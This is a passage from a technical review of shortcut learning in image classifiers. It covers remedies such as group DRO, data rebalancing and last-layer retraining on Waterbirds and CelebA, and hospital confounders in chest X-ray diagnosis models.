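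In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The larger the circle, the more the network relied on it, even when the circle was the less accurate cue. They also trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the bird larger or removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy on these birds. Backgrounds may be common shortcuts partly because they fill so much of the picture.

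This is evidence that architecture contributes to shortcut learning, but it does not provide a practical architectural fix. Developers cannot remove the nonlinearity, because a linear classifier cannot recognise objects in varied photographs. The depth experiments used small fully connected networks on artificial data, so they do not show that a shallower ResNet would rely less on backgrounds. The changes that helped on Waterbirds altered the images.

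### When equal margins are not enough

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the max-margin bias is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, most of them sharing the shortcut. With squared-error loss, which does not reward ever-larger margins, a cluster containing a share π of the examples gets a weight of

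π / (σ² + π)

if the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, and σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are almost equal. The shortcut can thus dominate because its examples are more numerous and vary among themselves.

Lim and colleagues also prove that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows without limit, the boundary approaches the one squared error produces. Margin control can therefore leave this bias in place. In a small two-dimensional experiment, a penalty of λ = 1 was enough to bring the two boundaries together.

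The objection limits the claim about margins but does not refute the second theorem. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, when there are more examples than inputs, only the rule that uses the perfect input alone has zero squared error. The bias that Lim and colleagues describe arises because no weighted sum of their inputs equals the label exactly. Real photographs are probably closer to Lim and colleagues' case, because even where hair colour determines the label, a network has to extract it from variable pixels.

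Margin control also does not help when the intended feature leaves the label uncertain. In the earlier example with cows and grass, a penalty on large scores would make the classifier less confident that a cow-like shape without grass is not a cow, but "not a cow" would still be the answer with the lowest loss.

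## Waterbirds and hair colour: rebalancing data and retraining the last layer

Puli and colleagues tested their margin-control losses on Waterbirds and on hair colour in CelebA, two tasks that many researchers use to test remedies for shortcuts. Both datasets label the spurious cue as well as the class, so researchers can compare remedies that use the cue labels with those that don't. On these tasks, specially designed training methods do little better than two much simpler methods, discarding images until the groups are the same size and retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network.

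### Two tasks with four groups each

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In the CelebA task, the person's sex is the spurious cue for blond hair, because the dataset contains few blond men.

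| Training images | Land background, or woman | Water background, or man |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |
| CelebA: blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| CelebA: not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

(Some later papers swap the two kinds of bird when they list these numbers.)

Multiplying odds, as in the example with cows and grass, shows which groups a network is likely to misclassify most often. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on land backgrounds, so a network that maximises accuracy should answer "waterbird" there only if its evidence from the bird outweighs those odds. This requires a bird detector that is right more than 98.4% of the time. For a landbird on water, the threshold is 85%. For a hair detector, it is 98% for a blond man and 76% for a blond woman.

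Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. With standard training, its average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. It classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that covers new ones.

The Waterbirds test set divides each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because a skewed set would contain too few birds on the less common background to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set, which developers use to choose settings, in the same way. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which is what a developer would normally have. To compute average accuracy, they weighted each combination of bird and background by its share of the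 training set.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

In an average loss over 4,795 images, the 56 waterbirds on land hardly count. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

max<sub>g</sub> (1/*n*<sub>g</sub>) Σ<sub>i in g</sub> loss(θ; *x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>),

where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training images in group *g*. This prepares the network for any mixture of the groups, since no mixture can have a higher average loss than the worst group on its own. It requires the group of every training image but not of the test images.

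The training algorithm gives each group an importance *q*<sub>g</sub> and repeats three steps.

1. Draw a training image from some group *g* and compute its loss.
2. Multiply *q*<sub>g</sub> by *e*<sup>η · loss</sup>, where η is a small constant, and rescale all the importances so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on that image, by an amount proportional to *q*<sub>g</sub>.

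Groups with high losses thus gain influence until the network handles them better.

A large network can memorise every training image, which brings even the worst group's loss close to zero and leaves group DRO with nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting every image, either by penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by training for a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

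| Setting | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Limiting the network made it perform worse on the rare groups under standard training, because a network that has to get some images wrong lowers its average loss most by misclassifying the smallest group. The same limit helped with group DRO, because a network that performed well on the rare training images then performed well on new ones too.

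Small groups still showed larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, with *C* a tuned constant, so that training put more weight on small groups. With this adjustment and a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy was lower than with standard training, by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 points on CelebA.

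The groups do not have to match the cue exactly. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the label for sex was used and 37.8% with standard training, though someone still had to suspect a cue related to sex.

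### Discarding images until the groups are equal

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether developers need a new training objective. They compared group DRO with methods that change only how often each image is used in training. They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings on each dataset and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

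| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Draw each class equally often | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Draw each group equally often | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Discard images until groups are equal | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

On these two tasks, the differences among the three methods that use group labels were not statistically significant. Discarding images is the fastest of the three because it leaves little to train on. Waterbirds shrinks to 224 images (four groups of 56), under 5% of the original set, and CelebA to 5,548 (four groups of 1,387), about 3%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or the other methods fail to make good use of the rest of the data.

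Standard training had much higher worst-group accuracy in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment, at 85.5% instead of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 79.7% instead of 41.1% on CelebA. The main reason is probably that Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point for every method by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, averaged over these two tasks and two text tasks. Group labels therefore helped more in choosing among trained networks than in training them.

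Drawing rare images more often and discarding common ones both balance the groups, but their results differ in long training. Idrissi and colleagues found that in deep networks with weak regularisation, drawing groups equally often lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy on average, while discarding lost only 1.5. The theory of margins predicts this difference. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for max-margin classifiers, cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst group's error when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

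On one of the text tasks, where the spurious cue appears in only a small part of the data, group DRO beat every balancing method by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding most of a dataset to remove a mild correlation does more harm than good.

Balancing the classes, which needs no group labels, may help for a further reason. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, argue that rare classes are especially prone to shortcuts because their few photographs tend to share a setting. They trained one network on a balanced set of small photographs and another on a version in which some classes were rare, then compared heat maps of the regions that supported each answer. The maps agreed closely for common classes and much less for rare ones. The second network therefore used different regions for rare classes,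 but the comparison doesn't show whether those regions were background.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) changed only the last layer of a ResNet50, a method they call deep feature reweighting. This layer combines 2,048 features into a score for each class.

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the standard way.
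2. Discard the last layer and keep all the others fixed.
3. Take a small set of images that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

On Waterbirds, about 500 images were enough to retrain the last layer. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, close to the best results for group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each task, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Fitting the last layer takes minutes at most, even on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

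The last layer can only weight and add up features that the earlier layers already provide. If those features had described only the background, no choice of weights could have separated waterbirds from landbirds on both backgrounds. The network must therefore have already represented the bird but given the background too much weight in its answer.

Tests on birds against a plain grey background support this reading, with no retraining of the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were correlated to different degrees. They then measured worst-group accuracy on the original test images and on those with grey backgrounds.

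| Training images | Original test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network trained only on images of birds against their usual backgrounds failed on most images where the background was wrong for the bird. Yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. Its score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When the two contributions add up in this way, giving the background less weight is enough to correct the prediction.

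### Where the bird features came from

All these Waterbirds networks were first trained to classify ImageNet images, which include many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the intended feature before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by varying how they trained the earlier layers before refitting the last one.

| Training of the earlier layers | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
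|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, features from a network that had never trained on the task gave 88.7%, while features learned from the task alone did little better than chance. Most of what the new last layer recovers there must therefore come from ImageNet pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues say the network did poorly without pretraining because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, with 162,770 images, the network learned to represent hair colour from skewed data alone. This makes CelebA much better evidence that standard training learns an intended feature even when the network relies on a shortcut.

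Kirichenko and colleagues ran a harder test on pictures with a handwritten digit above and an object below, on which Shah and colleagues had found that networks used only the digit. They made the lower half the intended feature and trained networks from scratch. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could use the network's features to classify the lower half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched and the lower half showed another digit, a refitted last layer scored 99%, compared with 92% for one on a network trained only on the upper digits. When the digit always matched and the lower half showed a car or truck, both scored roughly 60%, so training had taught the network nothing useful about vehicles. A few exceptions in the training data can therefore determine whether the network learns the intended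 feature well enough for a new last layer to use it.

Refitting the last layer works better when the earlier layers have not been trained on the same exceptions. On CelebA, refitting it on a balanced subset of the original training images gave 80.7%, compared with 88.3% on new images. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the blond men before training the earlier layers and used them only to refit the last layer, the result was 89.0%. The earlier layers probably memorise the blond men they are trained on, which makes those men's features easier to classify than the features of men the network has never seen. A last layer refitted on them then works less well on new images of blond men.

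Retraining the last layer also did less to reduce reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on Stylized-ImageNet, which raised the network's shape bias from 21% to 34%, far short of the 81% reached by training the whole network on those images. The earlier layers evidently provide some shape information, but much less than a network can learn when texture doesn't help it classify the training images.

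According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the follow-up study *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used last-layer retraining to compare the features learned by different methods. It found that standard training learns features highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO. Together with the pretraining results, this suggests that a network's pretraining data can affect its features more than the choice of robustness method. In the Waterbirds table above, omitting ImageNet pretraining lowers the score by 39 points, while group DRO and last-layer retraining differ by less than 2 points when both start from ImageNet.

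### What can replace group labels

All these methods need somebody to name the cue and label at least a few hundred images for it. One way round this is to use data from several sources. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, assumes that the intended feature predicts the label in the same way everywhere, while the spurious cue does not. It looks for features Φ(*x*) for which one final classifier *w* is the best possible in every source, or environment, *e*:

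minimise Σ<sub>e</sub> *R*<sub>e</sub>(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* minimising *R*<sub>e</sub>(· ∘ Φ) for every *e*,

where *R*<sub>e</sub> is the average loss in environment *e*.

Suppose grass identifies cows correctly 95% of the time in one country and 80% in another, while shape does so 90% of the time in both. Grass should then multiply the odds of "cow" by 19 in the first country and by 4 in the second, so no single classifier that uses grass is best in both. Shape multiplies the odds by 9 in each, so a classifier based on shape satisfies the condition. Finding this classifier requires a record of which country each photograph came from, but doesn't require knowing that grass is the problem.

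This information is lost if the photographs from both countries are pooled without country labels. Lin and colleagues proved in 2022, in a paper known as *ZIN*, that invariant features cannot in general be identified from such pooled data without extra information. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, also trained networks on the reverse of the Waterbirds task, where the label names the background and the bird is the spurious cue. If the background always matches the bird, both tasks have the same training images with the same two labels. Yet for a waterbird on land, any answer that is right for one task is wrong for the other. No algorithm, architecture or loss function can succeed at both tasks, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

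In the ordinary Waterbirds training set, the 240 birds on the wrong background are labelled by bird, not background, so their labels distinguish the two features. A method can use these images without group labels if it can find them and can assume that the intended feature fits every label. That assumption fails in the original cow example, where grass predicts the label correctly more often than the shape detector does.

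Methods that do without group labels in training differ mainly in how they look for exceptions. Just Train Twice uses a first network's mistakes. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee and colleagues, learns several output layers that all fit the training labels but disagree on other images, then chooses the most reliable one. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this choice depends on having enough exceptions in the validation set, because a rule based on the bird and one based on the background give different answers only on those images. A person can supply the information missing from the training data by labelling a few of the images on which the layers disagree.

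### Comparing several networks' views of the same images

The strongest recent results without group labels come from CHORD, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. CHORD looks for exceptions using other pretrained networks, on the theory that a cue hidden in one network's features may stand out in another's. For a ResNet-50, these networks include CLIP and several self-supervised encoders.

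1. Each helper computes features for every image and the average features of each class. It splits each class into images closer to their own class's average and images closer to another's, which are the suspected exceptions.
2. CHORD tests each split in the network under repair. It shrinks the features that separate the two parts of a class, then checks which suspected exceptions move back to their own class.
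3. The images that move back count as likely exceptions, with weights that depend on how many helpers support them.
4. CHORD retrains the last layer on batches that are half likely exceptions and half ordinary images.

The table compares it with earlier methods, using the figures that Li, Liu and colleagues report, with average accuracy in brackets. Three of the earlier methods also search for shortcuts without group labels. Evidential Alignment uses the network's uncertainty, ShortcutProbe uses its learned features, and NSF uses the way images cluster within a class.

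| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation set | 88.5% (90.9%) | 88.8% (89.9%) |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 90.8% (95.0%) | 83.4% (91.4%) |
| NSF | None | 91.1% (95.7%) | 84.3% (88.7%) |
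| Evidential Alignment | None | 92.2% (95.1%) | 84.4% (92.3%) |
| CHORD | None | 93.1% (95.5%) | 89.1% (90.8%) |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |

(Li, Liu and colleagues list Correct-n-Contrast as needing no group labels, but Kirichenko and colleagues count it among the methods that use them to choose settings.)

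CHORD matches methods that use group labels, but a balanced validation set helped its Waterbirds score. CHORD finds its exceptions and retrains the last layer on that set, in which Sagawa and colleagues had placed half of each kind of bird on each background. The background therefore doesn't predict the bird in those images, whether or not anyone looks for exceptions. CelebA is the better test, because nobody balanced its validation set in this way. There, CHORD scored 84.3% with only the network's own features and 89.1% with the helpers. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced the helpers' splits with random ones, the score fell to 75.3%, so the helpers contribute real information. That information comes from encoders that other developers trained on other data, and suitable encoders may not exist in specialised fields.

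The top CelebA scores, all between 88% and 89%, may be close to the limit set by the labelling errors that Puli and colleagues noticed. A one-point difference between methods is therefore weak evidence of which one best avoids the shortcut.

Li, Liu and colleagues also repeated both tasks with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, in place of the ResNet-50. With standard training, the transformer's worst-group accuracy was 79.0% on Waterbirds, 6 points higher than the ResNet-50's, and 39.7% on CelebA, 7 points lower. Retraining the last layer on rebalanced images with CHORD raised these scores to 89.4% and 87.4%, slightly below the ResNet-50's scores with CHORD. Across both tasks and both networks, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy by between 10 and 48 points, a larger change than replacing convolutions with attention made on either task.

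## Chest X-rays: the hospital as a shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately correlated birds with backgrounds in Waterbirds. Medical researchers can create a similar correlation by accident when they pool X-rays from several hospitals to get a larger training set. Hospitals use different equipment and treat different patients, so a network that can tell which hospital an X-ray came from can use that information to help predict the diagnosis.

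### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to detect pneumonia in images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images as an external test. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without.

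| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on X-rays from either NIH or Mount Sinai did significantly worse on X-rays from the other. They also scored lower on X-rays from Indiana than on those from their own hospital, but with only 39 cases of pneumonia in the Indiana images, those differences were not statistically significant.

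The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. The pooled AUC is higher because many of its comparisons are between a Mount Sinai patient and an NIH patient. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images are labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH, so Mount Sinai has 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia cases and NIH has 80% of their other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would give an AUC of about 0.86, the average of these two shares. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

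The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Recognising the hospital doesn't help the network when all the images come from the same system, and 0.815 is still higher than the network scored within either training hospital. Pooling the data made the internal test misleading, but did not clearly make the network worse.

### Why the hospital predicts the disease

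Part of the difference in prevalence is real. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to move to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Another part of the difference comes from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

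The odds of pneumonia are about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, a ratio of 43. If the appearance of the lungs in an X-ray multiplies these odds by 9, the probability of pneumonia is 82% for a Mount Sinai patient but 10% for an NIH patient. A network that maximises accuracy on the pooled images should therefore use the hospital as well as the lungs, just as the best predictor in the cow example used the grass. At a third hospital, the odds of pneumonia before seeing the X-ray may differ from those at both Mount Sinai and NIH.

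Networks can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that networks detect differences in image processing or compression, much like the camera traces in web photographs.

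Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays from inpatient wards from those from the emergency department without error. The researchers later noticed that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

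### Varying the prevalence

Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in prevalence between the hospitals encourage the shortcut. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept overall prevalence at 5% but divided the cases differently between the hospitals in each group.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
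| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. Unequal prevalence, in either direction, raised the pooled score and lowered the Indiana score. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for Indiana with equal prevalence (0.645 to 0.819) and in the most harmful case (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

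### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated such detectors and tested what they had learned.

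DeGrave and colleagues used two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of patients without the disease. The second seemed less likely to contain shortcuts because all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain, but its positive and negative images still came from separate collections. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. When tested on the other dataset, their AUC fell to 0.76 in one case and 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about three-fifths in the second.

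Much simpler networks had the same problem, and so did networks tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second result makes it less likely that the drop came from patients whose X-rays looked normal.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the detectors were using. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left-right markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative images into positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways but also changed the markers and the image borders, and the altered images reliably fooled the detectors.

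Editing the images by hand gave more direct evidence. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even. For the positive image, they fell from about 22,000:1 to about 79:1. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is only one pair of images, but it shows how strongly a detector can respond to a marker unrelated to the disease.

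Half the detectors' performance disappeared on outside data, and some of what remained could rest on cues common to both datasets, such as the patient's sex or position. The researchers therefore conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They showed that networks can detect the patient's sex in images from new hospitals, but they did not measure how much such cues contributed, so "a minority" is an estimate. A good score at another hospital does not prove that a network uses the lungs. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* therefore combines tests at outside hospitals in Leeds and Spain with a check for confounding that changes which patients count as positive, for example by including other kinds of pneumonia.

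When all the positive X-rays come from one source and all the negative ones from another, changing the network cannot reliably help. The same is true in Waterbirds when the background always matches the bird. A method that removes everything that identifies the source will also remove everything that identifies the disease, and the data cannot be rebalanced because neither source has both kinds of patient. Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that new architectures had a limited effect, while better data had a sizable one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

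These detectors probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use of the detectors was "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

### Adding a second hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding data from a second hospital helps when each hospital has both healthy and sick patients. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding", they trained one DenseNet-121 on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They tested both networks on images from both hospitals and recorded worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy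 among four groups: the positive and negative images from each hospital.

Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though it made the training images more like the test images. When Compton and colleagues held training set size constant, the share rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of a second hospital therefore comes from having more images.

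They attribute the losses to a correlation that appears only when the data are combined. For example, 6.8% of cases in MIMIC have pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH collection, so an image's origin predicts the label in the combined data but not within either hospital. A network that learns this shortcut should do better where the shortcut is right (sick MIMIC patients and healthy NIH patients) and worse where it is wrong (healthy MIMIC patients and sick NIH patients). Of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, 37 fitted this pattern.

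The X-rays contained information about their source. A linear classifier could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the internal outputs of networks trained only to detect disease, including hospitals those networks had never trained on. A network trained to recognise the source identified which of the four collections an image came from 73% of the time using only a central square of 8 × 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing.

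Part of the losses may have another cause. Adding a hospital with few cases makes a disease rarer in the training set as a whole, so a network would predict it less often even if it could not tell the hospitals apart. The median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart, probably because both conditions are uncommon and the networks seldom predicted them. Compton and colleagues found that for most diseases, the losses were greatest when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one. That finding fits both the shortcut and the effect of rarity. The pattern in the 37 cases is better evidence for the shortcut.

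To remove the correlation, they discarded images, usually of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower disease prevalence until both hospitals had the same prevalence. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had lowered it, but in 14 of the 47, training on a single hospital was still better. Where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful images. Discarding healthy patients also makes the disease more common in the data overall, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing the shortcut.

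In theory, balancing can also fail when a network cannot identify the hospital from the image. Suppose that a faint shadow on an X-ray can come from either a disease or one hospital's machine. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, the shadow is stronger evidence of disease at the hospital without that machine. A network that cannot distinguish the hospitals has to average over the two, so its errors will differ between them. Compton and colleagues found some support for this. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the networks trained to detect it contained the least information about the hospital.

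### Separating disease from confounder

A model-side alternative is feature disentanglement, which tries to keep information about the disease and information about the confounder (here, the spurious cue) in separate parts of the network's internal output. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. In most of them, the network turns an image into two short lists of numbers, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>. One linear classifier predicts the disease from *z*<sub>1</sub> and another predicts the confounder from *z*<sub>2</sub>. Training minimises

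½(loss for the disease + loss for the confounder) + λ*D*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>),

where *D* measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Müller and Berens tried three choices of *D*: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy. They also tested an adversarial method, which trains a single list to defeat a classifier for the confounder, much as Stojnić and colleagues' added layer did for JPEG settings.

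They used three datasets, each with one known confounder:

- handwritten digits, with thin or thick strokes as the confounder;
- CheXpert X-rays showing fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), with the patient's sex as the confounder;
- retinal scans showing deposits called drusen, with an artificial image filter as the confounder.

In each training set, they selected images so that the confounder matched the label 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on images where the two were uncorrelated and on images where the correlation was reversed. Rebalancing here means drawing the rare combinations of confounder and label more often. The table gives AUC as a percentage, how often a simple classifier correctly guessed the patient's sex from *z*<sub>1</sub> (or from the adversarial method's single list), and the training time on the X-rays.

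| Method | X-rays, no correlation | X-rays, reversed | Retina, reversed | Sex guessed (chance: 50%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79 | 46 | 74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 85 | 72 | 92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 88 | 85 | 98 | 54% | 3 |
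| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 97 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 86 | 84 | 97 | 50% | 23 |
| Mean discrepancy | 74 | 49 | 82 | 82% | 5 |
| Mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 82 | 77 | 93 | 60% | 1 |

Müller and Berens recommend distance correlation with rebalancing as the best compromise between performance and training time. On the X-rays, however, its AUC was not clearly better than that of rebalancing alone, because scores varied by 4 or 5 points between training runs. Its advantage in AUC appears mainly on the retinal scans, where the confounder was artificial. It did remove more information about the patient's sex, which might matter if the correlation changed in some other way.

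Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because its penalty otherwise works against accuracy. If the disease and the confounder match in 95% of the images, two lists that predict them well must also be correlated, which the penalty discourages. The same reasoning should apply to mutual information, yet that method worked well without rebalancing. It was also by far the slowest, because it trains an extra network to estimate the dependence. On the digits it took 501 minutes, compared with one minute for rebalancing.

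Maximum mean discrepancy did poorly, which Müller and Berens think may be due to its sensitivity to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason, judging by the formula, may be that it measures whether *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If *z*<sub>1</sub> were an exact copy of *z*<sub>2</sub>, the penalty would be close to zero even though each completely determined the other.

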